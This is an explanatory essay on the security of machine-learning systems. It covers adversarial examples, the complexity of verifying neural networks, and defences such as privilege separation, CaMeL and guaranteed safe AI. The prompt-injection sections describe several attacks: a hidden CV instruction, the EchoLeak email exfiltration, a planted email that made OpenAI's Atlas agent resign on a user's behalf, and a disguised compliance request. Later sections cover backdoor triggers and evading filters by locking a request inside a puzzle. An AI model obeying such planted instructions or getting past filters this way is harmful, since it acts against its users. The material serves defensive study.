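*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a method can resist attack on the same task. Two random inner points are about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and an inner and an outer point about 1.64. The method links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41. A new inner point is then linked to the inner training points, while a new outer point is left unlinked, and moving either point a little seldom changes this. Giving each point the label of its nearest neighbour fails because outer points are generally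 closer to inner points than to one another. The linking method can still make mistakes, but the share of points it misclassifies shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This is fast enough to cancel the √n in the formula, so the theorem no longer implies that mistakes must be nearby.

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a more general method for turning an accurate network into a provably robust one. In the spheres example, it protects only against smaller input changes than the best possible method would.

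### Does the argument apply to photographs?

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction to two spheres. It proved, for any way of assigning labels to inputs, that most members of a class are either mislabelled or close to an input with another label if the class's own label covers at most half of all possible inputs. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, if a class is spread evenly over half the surface, at most 6 in 100,000 of its members are both correctly labelled and more than 0.2 from any input with another label.

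This is true even of a perfect classifier, because Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby input that gets a different label as an adversarial example, even if that label is correct. The result is worrying only where the change is so small that a person would still see the same object.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on how spread out a class is. A photograph made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube whose longest diagonal is √3,072, or about 55. If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, a change of length 1 would suffice for more than 99.9 per cent of its members. If each number instead keeps to half its range, the class is 2³⁰⁷² times as dense, and the theorem guarantees nothing until the change reaches a length of about 18. A change that large shifts a typical number by a third of its full range, which anyone would notice. Real photographs are more concentrated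 still, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the theorem guarantees even less about them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise warns that real data may lie on a structured surface rather than be spread over a sphere.

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether having more dimensions in itself makes a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 by repeating every pixel four times. Ordinary networks were easier to fool on the larger images. But the researchers proved that the change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles in length, as does the image itself, so enlarging the images makes the task no harder and the weakness came from the training. The researchers then compared the enlarged digits, with 3,136 numbers each, to colour photographs of ten kinds of object,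 with 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, even after both networks had been trained on attacked images, which the researchers attributed to the greater variety within each class of photographs.

On the digits, Gilmer and colleagues found that an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had its nearest error at an average distance of 1.3, but they could construct an error set covering 1 per cent of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. The geometry would therefore allow a network to be about five times as robust without being more accurate.

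Training may not be the only cause, though. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that a common type of image network has adversarial examples before training, when its weights are random. The proof uses another isoperimetric inequality, this time about rotations. The result covers only random networks, and trained ones might be more or less vulnerable.

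Shafahi and colleagues mention some ways around their theorems. A classifier might answer "don't know" to anything unfamiliar, but an attacker could then push ordinary photographs into that category and disable the system. The "don't know" answer resembles a compiler's check for an overwritten buffer, which turns a takeover into a crash. Adversarial examples might also exist but be too hard to find. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how changes are measured. The geometry therefore makes nearby mistakes likely for networks that err at all on varied, high-dimensional data, but it gives no figure for any real network.

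### Instructions and data in one channel

Text is made of separate tokens, so theorems about small steps on a sphere do not carry over directly to language models. Attackers of these models also have an easier method, prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines as a third party's malicious instructions entering a model's conversation. For example, a job candidate might hide a line in their CV telling a model to approve it for interview. If a recruiter asks the model to score the CV and it follows that line, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

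The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Attackers have long exploited confusion between data and instructions. The overlong message to `store` ends up directing the processor, and text typed into a website can be run as a database command. The database problem can be solved completely if the website sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, because the database then never treats that text as a command.

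A language model has no place for such a gap. The recruiter's request and the candidate's CV become one sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts the next one. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it, but these measures only change the probabilities of the model's predictions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Blocking particular phrases helps little because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

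This makes prompt injection a problem of attack surface. Consider an email assistant with ten tools, such as sending messages and opening files, that run with its owner's rights. If the assistant reads only its owner's requests, the tools score 10 × 3/3 = 10 in the scoring system of Manadhata and colleagues, because an attacker would have to log in to use them. Once it reads incoming mail, any stranger can try to steer the tools, and the score rises to 10 × 3/1 = 30, even though the owner has added no tools and changed no code.

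Teaching slides from UT Austin describe EchoLeak, an attack of this kind in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns organisations that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models they are built on, including prompt injection.

### Can anyone fix it?

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. He trusts ordinary software that limits what the model can do more than attempts to keep malicious text away from it.

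*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about OpenAI's browser agent, says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Any email, document or web page the agent reads may contain hostile text, and the agent can do most of what its user can do in the browser. OpenAI admits that this makes firm guarantees difficult.

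OpenAI is more hopeful about reducing the risk. It trained a language model to attack the agent. The model could try each attack in a simulation and read the agent's reasoning before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

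Training a network on a set of attacks is the equivalent of finding and fixing defects in code. But a length check in `store` stops every overlong message, while the training only makes similar attacks less likely to succeed and leaves it unclear which others still work. The stock model of vulnerabilities assumes that each repair removes one, and it has no obvious way to represent a repair that only lowers the probability that an attack succeeds.

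OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have become less likely to follow crude instructions planted in web pages, and that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. OpenAI has an interest in saying so and does not give a rate. The paper also reports that attackers have responded by writing messages that look like normal business. One such message, reported by outside researchers in 2025, posed as a follow-up about a company reorganisation and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". It worked in half of the tests in which the user made a particular request.

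According to OpenAI, filters that sort incoming text into harmless and malicious usually miss attacks like this, because they would have to recognise a lie without knowing the circumstances. Großmann cites a similar finding from a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, in which detectors did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. Großmann also notes general proofs that checking networks or filtering their output can be computationally intractable.

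OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist such manipulation better than a person does, though it adds that using one may not always be practical or affordable. Even if models reach that point, attacks could well remain common. If better training cut the success rate of the reorganisation email from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, a rate many employers would welcome among their staff, an attacker who sent it to the assistants of 100,000 people would still succeed about 1,000 times. The attacker could also practise first on a copy of the same assistant until the wording worked.

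## What has been proved about verifying neural networks?

A proof could protect a model against an experienced attacker better than a low failure rate can. Verifying a neural network means proving that every input in a stated set leads to an acceptable output, or finding one that does not. Researchers have worked out how hard this is for several kinds of network. Most results are discouraging, but they describe the hardest cases, and verification programs already succeed on some small networks.

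### A puzzle inside a network

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the step in which a neural network sets negative sums to zero, and it is enough to make verification hard. Wurm (2026) shows why in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* by building a network that contains a logic puzzle.

Suppose a host is choosing whom to invite from 50 people and has 200 conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "Ana comes, or Ben stays away, or Caro comes". A guest list meets a condition if at least one alternative is true. The network has one input for each person, 1 if that person comes and 0 if not. For each condition it counts the true alternatives, s, and calculates ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 0 when s is 0 and 1 when s is 1, 2 or 3. Its output is the number of conditions that the list meets. Besides the inputs, the network has four nodes for each person, two for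 each condition and one for the output, which makes 601. A set of inputs between 0 and 1 never gives a higher output than the guest list it rounds to.

Proving that the output always stays below 200 is therefore the same task as proving that no guest list meets every condition. There are 2^50 possible lists, or about 10^15. Puzzles of this form are NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed list, but nobody knows a method that always finds a valid list quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. A verifier that worked quickly on every ReLU network would provide one.

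Verification is also no harder than these puzzles. If we are told which ReLUs output zero and which pass their sum on, the rest is linear arithmetic, and standard methods can quickly check whether it allows a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later corrected the proof.

Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete, and proving that there is none belongs to the complementary class, co-NP. Wurm placed several other properties in co-NP, including two that a bank's regulator might care about: whether a higher income can ever lower an applicant's credit score, and whether the decision would change if the applicant's sex were different.

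### Backdoors, transformers and loops

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone plants during training. A road-sign classifier might work normally, except that a yellow sticker on any sign makes it label the sign "speed limit 80". Searching for a backdoor means looking for a trigger, here the sticker, that gives every image the attacker's label. Checking one suspected sticker means checking every image that could carry it, which is already a hard verification problem, and there are many possible stickers.

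Wurm proved that this search is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level harder than NP, if the trigger consists of values from a fixed list, like the pixels of a digital image. A verifier for ReLU networks therefore could not find every trigger in a reasonable number of runs, unless complexity classes that most specialists believe are different turn out to be the same. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their proof concerns one way of planting a backdoor, while Wurm's concerns the search in general.

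Verifying a network is harder still when its stored weights may contain faults. When only the inputs vary, the network multiplies unknown numbers by known ones. When a radiation strike or an attacker may have altered the weights, it multiplies unknown numbers together, and verification is hard even without ReLUs.

Most large language models are transformers, networks whose attention mechanism lets each position in a text take in information from other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether a simplified transformer, whose attention picks out exactly one position at a time, accepts any text at all. The answer would matter to someone checking, for example, whether a model can ever approve a forbidden payment.

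In one example from Bergsträßer and colleagues, the network accepts only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter after each number and rules about which letters can follow one another. Such a text has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. A counter with 20 binary digits needs a moderately larger network, but the text then has about 23 million symbols. A cleverer construction can count to 2^(2^N) with a network whose size grows modestly with N. When N is 10, that number is more than 10^308, and a search for an accepted text may have to reach texts that long. Deciding whether a network accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete and therefore provably intractable, whereas NP-complete problems are only widely believed to be intractable.

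The proof needs texts of unlimited length, but real models accept a limited number of tokens, so nobody could enter a text of 10^308 symbols. But results that would help a verifier are scarce. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works deal with verifying transformers, and researchers have yet to explore which general questions about them are decidable.

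Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a ReLU network only four numbers wide can imitate any computer program if it runs repeatedly on its own output. The network stores the program's memory, a row of 0s and 1s, in the base-4 digits of a single number, using the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. For example, the row 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375 in decimal. Repeated runs read and change these digits as the program would. It is therefore undecidable whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden state.

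Imitating every program this way requires numbers with unlimited digits. A 64-bit number holds at most 32 base-4 digits, so on an ordinary computer the network could imitate only programs with very little memory. Limiting the number of runs also makes the question decidable, though it can remain very hard. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete if the network calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real networks do.

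Language models also run in a loop, adding each new token to the text they use to predict the next one. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Jiang and colleagues showing that transformers with softmax attention, the usual kind, are Turing-complete, meaning they can imitate any program.

| Network | Question | Complexity | What the class means |
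|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network that runs once | Can an allowed input give a forbidden output? | NP-complete | Checking a proposed answer is quick, but no known method always finds one quickly |
| ReLU network that runs once | Is there a backdoor trigger? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Even checking a proposed answer can be as hard as an NP-complete problem |
| Network without ReLUs, with uncertain weights | Can a fault in the weights give a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete | As hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
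| Network with a fixed number of bits | Does it meet a specification written in terms of bits? | PSPACE-complete | Solvable with a moderate amount of memory, but probably not in a moderate time |
| Transformer with one-position attention | Does it accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete | The memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network |
| ReLU network of width 4 in a loop, with a limit written as an ordinary number | Can it reach a forbidden state in time? | NEXP-complete | Even checking a proposed answer can take exponential time |
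| ReLU network of width 4 in a loop, with no limit | Can it ever reach a forbidden state? | Undecidable | No algorithm is right about every network |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. The loop with a limit is NEXP-complete because a limit of a million takes seven digits to write and a million runs to check. If the limit is written in tally marks, the problem is only NP-complete, because the limit then has as many marks as there are runs to check.

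The result on ReLU networks was published in peer-reviewed form in 2017. Bergsträßer and colleagues first released their result as a preprint in October 2025. The proofs about backdoors and narrow looping networks are preprints from September and November 2026, so probably few other specialists have examined them yet.

### Proof by example

Another approach is to test a network on many examples. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) studied how many examples a tester needs to be certain that a network computes the intended function, when the tester knows the network's size and type but sees only its inputs and outputs.

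A circuit that reads 40 bits and answers yes or no can be built from gates that each add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. One extra gate can recognise a single pattern of 40 bits and force the wrong answer for it. There are 2^40 patterns, about 1.1 trillion, so there are as many faulty circuits, each wrong about one pattern. A correct answer on one pattern rules out only the circuit that is faulty on that pattern, so the tester has to try all 1.1 trillion to rule out every faulty circuit.

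Some circuits can be certified with a modest number of examples if the tester knows that they have no spare gates, but all of them need exponentially many if there might be one spare gate. In transformers, adding one attention head, a unit that looks up information elsewhere in the text, and six more numbers at each position is enough to have the same effect. Large language models presumably have much more spare capacity than that.

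Tolerating a few mistakes does not help, because an attacker needs only one. By the rule of three, testing 3 million random inputs without finding an error gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. But a circuit with 1.1 trillion possible inputs could still be wrong on about 1.1 million of them.

The theorem proves that such faulty networks exist, but does not establish whether training produces them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some models made no errors in extensive checks but then made mistakes on a larger test, and different models often failed on different inputs. The task was small, and the researchers knew the right answer to every sum. The questions people ask a language model rarely have known answers. However, a developer can read a model's weights, while the theorem assumes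 a tester who cannot.

### Filters

A developer who cannot verify a model might still check its inputs and outputs. Großmann describes a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues that no efficient input filter can protect every model. They constructed language models for which no such filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identified settings in which judging the output is intractable.

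A filter that has less computing time than the model it protects can fail to recognize a harmful request. Suppose a prompt contains a request locked inside a puzzle that takes ten minutes of computing to solve. A model that works on the puzzle for ten minutes will read the request, but a filter that has one second per prompt cannot tell whether the request is for a recipe or a weapon. The filter could refuse every locked message, as a sound analysis rejects every program it cannot prove safe, but then harmless users could not send them. It could instead spend ten minutes solving the puzzle, which would make filtering take about as much computing as running the model.

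The proof about input filters shows that unfilterable models exist, but not whether any commercial models are among them. Even a weak filter can stop the many attackers who do not disguise their requests.

### Is alignment undecidable?

Some researchers argue that no algorithm can decide whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in a peer-reviewed 2021 paper that it is undecidable whether a sufficiently capable system's action will cause harm. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) listed the impossibility of containing such a system as proven, but marked the broader claim that AI is uncontrollable as less rigorous and dependent on degenerate conditions.

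In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues assume that people have already written a judge, a program that reads an input and an output and says whether the output is acceptable. No checker can decide, for every model, whether the judge would accept all its outputs, because the argument against a checker for the password file also applies here, with "aligned" in place of "never sends the file". Großmann cites a 2026 paper in which Agarwal reached the same conclusion for Turing-complete systems and found the problem NP-hard for networks that run once.

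Melo and colleagues accept that people can still prove particular models aligned, and propose building systems from parts that developers have already proved acceptable.

Fox objects that Rice's theorem cannot, in general, settle whether it is possible to decide if a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. For example, whether an owner can switch a machine off may depend on its wiring rather than on what its program computes. Fox disagrees with Alfonseca and colleagues and concludes that deciding such traits may be possible.

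The objection is correct that a trait is not undecidable just because we can name it. But a trait outside the scope of Rice's theorem may still be undecidable, and the theorem does cover many important rules, including the one about the password file.

Restricting the question to intelligent machines does not avoid the problem either. Q, the program in the proof of Rice's theorem, sends the password file only if another program stops. Someone could give a capable assistant this behaviour without making it less intelligent.

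### Finite models and agents that stop

If a model reads a text of limited length with limited precision and then gives an answer, questions about it are decidable in principle, because it has a finite number of possible inputs. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that checked 10^80 texts a second, roughly one for each atom in the visible universe, would check fewer than 10^98 in the age of the universe.

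An agent is different because it acts in a loop, can save notes, and may decide for itself when to finish. If its storage has no fixed limit, Rice's theorem applies. Any real computer has finite storage, but Melo and colleagues point out that checking every state of one computer would take a much bigger computer, and checking that one would take an even bigger one.

They propose that every AI system be guaranteed to stop. A counter could force an agent into a final state after a set number of steps, as developers already force language models to stop after a maximum number of tokens. They suggest keeping the number of final states small, perhaps 32, so that experts can analyse each one. A second safeguard applies the judge to every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless answer. The judge then assesses one output at a time, so nobody needs to verify the model.

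These measures are easy to apply, but a decidable question can still be impractical to answer. An agent that reads 1,000 new tokens at each of 1,000 steps always stops, but it can receive 10^5,000,000 different sequences of text, too many to check. Verification also requires a judge of the agent's output, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty. If the output is a program, Rice's theorem applies to the judge as well, so a judge that never accepts a harmful program must also reject some harmless ones.

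Gumbau Mezquita replies that this remedy certifies one fixed system at a time, while an AI that rewrites its own program becomes a new system with every change. His 2026 preprint proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such AI, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He argues that supervision by a second AI would not solve the problem, since any supervisor capable of auditing the first would need a supervisor of its own. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified, though the resources required may be prohibitive.

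Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about changes is Rice's theorem in another form, and engineers can get around it in the same way. They can forbid the AI to install a new version without a proof that it is safe, so they do not have to predict the effect of every possible change. Linux similarly refuses to load a program that its verifier cannot approve. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such rules as a sacrifice of generality, but his theorem does not show how much an AI would lose by obeying them.

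*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) reaches the much stronger conclusion that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. Yao argues that safety engineers have to list the ways a system can fail, and that people use machine learning precisely where they cannot write such a list. Yao also claims that verifying safety is co-NP-complete, but reported that a machine check of the paper's main theorems was still in progress.

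Even if that theorem is correct, co-NP-completeness describes the hardest cases and does not show that any particular system is unverifiable. People also sometimes use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can state. For example, engineers can write down rules for avoiding aircraft collisions, and researchers have proved that some neural networks that advise aircraft on this task follow some of those rules.

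### What verifiers can prove today

A verifier can start by working out a range for each part of a network, instead of trying every input. Suppose a network calculates ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), as in the guest-list puzzle, where x can be any number from 0 to 2, and the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores that both parts depend on the same x. The eBPF verifier rejects safe programs because of the same mistake.

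The verifier then splits the problem at x = 1. Below 1, the second part is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. Above 1, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases complete the proof for infinitely many inputs. If a network has 601 ReLUs and each could be active or inactive, there may be 2^601 cases, but good bounds often settle most of them without splitting.

An annual competition shows what this approach can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averages about two and a half minutes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance,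 so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that proves it.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the network's output |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every value in a photograph changes by up to 1/255 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The proposed settings break physical limits by no more than a set amount |
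| Generator of road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The car in the picture is about as far away as requested |
| VGGNet-16, for photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if between one and all of the values change |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The generator of road scenes has up to 68 million weights, but only five of its inputs vary, and only within small ranges. In some of the verification problems for VGGNet-16, only a single pixel varies.

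Of the networks in the table, the vision transformers are the most similar to language models. Their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. A proof about one photograph still covers a great many images. If each of the photograph's 3,072 values may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3^3,072, or about 10^1465, versions of it. So a network can sometimes be verified on a set of inputs far too large to enumerate, if the inputs are all close together.

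GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, over two million times as many as these transformers, and makers of the latest models usually keep their sizes secret. The properties people want from language models are also harder to state precisely. A verifier can check the statement "every image close to this one has the same label", but nobody has written an equally precise statement of "never help someone build a weapon", and faster verifiers would not solve that problem.

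Verifiers have improved with the help of AI. Two researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on years of research by a large team. Neither result affects the theorems, which limit every verifier regardless of who writes it.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels may count as a violation on one machine and not on another. For 2026 the organisers ruled that an input proves a violation only if it breaks the property in a fixed reference program, with no tolerance. Tools still earned points for inputs that missed by at most 0.0001, but such an input could not prove another tool wrong.

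A trained network may be much easier to verify than one designed to contain a puzzle, but this is not guaranteed. According to Wurm, Soltanalian proved that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification fast on average, unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity is false. Verification is therefore hard for more than a few unusual arrangements of weights.

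Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, as the designers of one of the vision transformers did. This can reduce accuracy. The two transformers correctly sorted only 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test photographs into ten kinds of object, while the best unrestricted networks get well over 90 per cent right.

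## Can a reliable system be built from unreliable parts?

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, and most ordinary programs contain some defects. Engineers who have to use such parts try to arrange them so that one failure does little damage. A twin-engine airliner, for example, can land on one engine. Software designers get a similar effect mostly by limiting what each part of a system can access.

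### Dividing a program

An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory, which other processes cannot read or change without the kernel's permission. Suppose the message server is a single process that receives messages, saves them to disk and checks passwords. A stranger who sends `store` an overlong message can take over the whole process, including the passwords. Its designers could instead split it into three processes: a receiver that runs `store` and may not open any file, a filer that saves messages, and a password checker that answers only yes or no. The overflow is still there, but a stranger who takes over the receiver can now only read incoming messages and pass false ones to the filer.

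Privilege separation splits a program into parts and gives each only the privileges it needs, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised. It fails if a defect in the kernel lets a compromised part break out. The kernel therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, the code that must be correct for a security rule to hold. Designers want this code to be small enough to test thoroughly or to prove correct, as the seL4 team proved its kernel.

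The Linux kernel is large because device drivers, file systems and network code all run inside it, with complete control of the machine. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts the kernel at 26 MLOC. Even at 0.5 defects per KLOC, that would mean about 13,000 defects. The seL4 microkernel, which leaves these services outside the kernel, has about 9 KLOC.

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much this would help. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 and assessed what each could do to a carefully written application if the same services ran on a microkernel. The application needed the network, the disk and the screen. Two of the researchers judged each vulnerability separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little documentation to classify.

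| Effect on the application if Linux's services ran on a microkernel | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided that the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| It can lose a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| Attackers can still read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as before | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel would therefore have made 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities harmless to this application, and 96 per cent would no longer have been critical. Most of this benefit came from dividing the system, since verification accounts for only 12 of the 112 vulnerabilities. One vulnerability in the first row was in a driver for wireless devices. A negative length could make the driver copy far too much data from the network into a buffer, much as `store` does. In Linux this could give an attacker control of the whole machine. On a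 microkernel the attacker would control only a driver that can communicate with the Wi-Fi service and little else. One of the five vulnerabilities that remained as severe as before was in a touchscreen driver. It let an attacker replace the software that starts the phone, and so take control before any kernel was running.

The 96 per cent includes 43 vulnerabilities that would still expose or corrupt data. The comparison also assumed a hypothetical system and an application that encrypts its own files and trusts the services around it as little as possible, which few existing programs do. Gernot Heiser helped to design seL4 and has an interest in the result, though the method is open enough for a sceptic to repeat.

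Makers have often rejected microkernels for being slow, because a request to a service must pass through the kernel to another process and back. In the talk slides *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025) estimated this overhead for a busy system that makes 61,000 requests a second. If each request needs two round trips of 1,000 processor cycles, they use 122 million cycles a second, or 4 per cent of a 3 GHz processor. This rough estimate suggests that speed is no longer a good reason to keep millions of lines of code in the trusted core. A better reason is the existing Linux code and everything that depends on it.

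### Firefox's boundaries

In Firefox, an attacker who has taken over a website's sandboxed process still has to escape into the privileged parent process, which performs operations that sandboxed processes aren't allowed to perform.

Mozilla tested this boundary in 2026 by letting AI models assume that the sandboxed process was already compromised. Of the twelve bug reports it published as a sample, five describe ways across a boundary of this kind. One of these bugs was in the code that isolates third-party libraries inside a process, which did not properly check a value it copied out. Random testing seldom finds such bugs, so for years the boundary had probably looked stronger than it was. It still gave some protection, since the models never got past the frozen JavaScript prototypes.

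### When layers multiply

If two layers of defence each let through 1 per cent of attacks and fail independently, both fail in 1 per cent of 1 per cent of attacks, or 0.01 per cent. If instead a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a defect in a library that both use, that cause alone defeats both layers in 0.1 per cent of attacks. The remaining failures, 0.9 per cent for each layer, coincide by chance in another 0.008 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, roughly eleven times the rate for fully independent failures.

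| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | If a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

Adding a third layer achieves almost nothing if all the layers can fail from the same cause. Designers would do better to look for what the layers have in common.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that the failure probabilities of several safeguards on an AI system can be multiplied together if the failures are independent. One of its examples is a group of different models that all look for malicious inputs. But developers train such models in similar ways on much the same text, and Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fool another trained separately. A second model is therefore likely to share many of the first one's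 mistakes. A check that works in an entirely different way, such as a list of approved payment recipients, may share very few.

Attackers also try more than once. If two layers each fail 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 10 per cent chance of getting through both when their failures are independent, but a 66 per cent chance when a tenth of failures share a cause. An attacker who can practise on each layer separately needs far fewer attempts. Breaking one layer takes 100 attempts on average, so breaking two in turn takes about 200. Breaking both at once, without learning which one stopped the attack, would take 10,000 if their failures are independent. Mozilla's testers worked on the sandbox by itself, and anyone can do the same because Firefox's source code is public.

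### A model that reads but does not act

Training makes an AI agent that reads email less likely to fall for prompt injection, and privilege separation can limit the damage when it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a system that uses privilege separation.

Suppose the owner of an email assistant writes: "Pay the plumber's invoice that came this morning." A planning model sees this request, but no emails, and writes a short program:

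```
mail = find_email(sender="plumber", date=today)
bill = read(mail, "account number and amount")
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

A different model carries out the `read` step. It receives the email but has no tools, so it can only fill in the two blanks. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the lines in order. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the owner's whole mailbox to a stranger, the planning model never receives it, and the reading model has no tools to carry it out.

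A dishonest email could still supply the wrong account number. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where every value came from and checks a rule before each use of a tool. A rule might require the owner to confirm any payment to an account number taken from an email. The interpreter and its rules are the trusted core here, so the protection does not depend on how often the reading model is tricked.

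Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without protection. The first version of the paper gave 67 per cent for CaMeL. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Completing seven fewer tasks in a hundred is a moderate loss for a bank, but probably more than most people would accept when planning a holiday.

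Some of the loss is unavoidable. If the owner writes "do the things on the list Anna sent me", the planning model cannot write the program without reading the list, but the design keeps other people's instructions away from that model. Somebody also has to write the rules, and owners who must confirm many payments may stop reading what they confirm. CaMeL also does not protect against false information, so if an email falsely says that a meeting has moved, the assistant will report that it has.

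### Proofs about actions

CaMeL guarantees that an agent obeys rules about where data may go. Guaranteed safe AI aims for guarantees about how an AI system's actions affect the world. Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

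The specification for a warehouse robot might be that it must never hit a person while it is moving. In the world model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and can brake to a stop in half a second, covering half a metre, while people move at no more than 3 metres per second. A person covers at most 1.5 metres in that half second, so if the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 2 metres, it will have stopped before they meet. A neural network nobody understands may choose the robot's route, as long as a simple program that applies this rule can override it.

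The proof covers every way a person could move at up to 3 metres per second, so it does not depend on predicting what anyone will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for human behaviour that is too complicated to model. Like any sound analysis, it rejects some harmless actions, and in a crowded warehouse the robot would hardly move.

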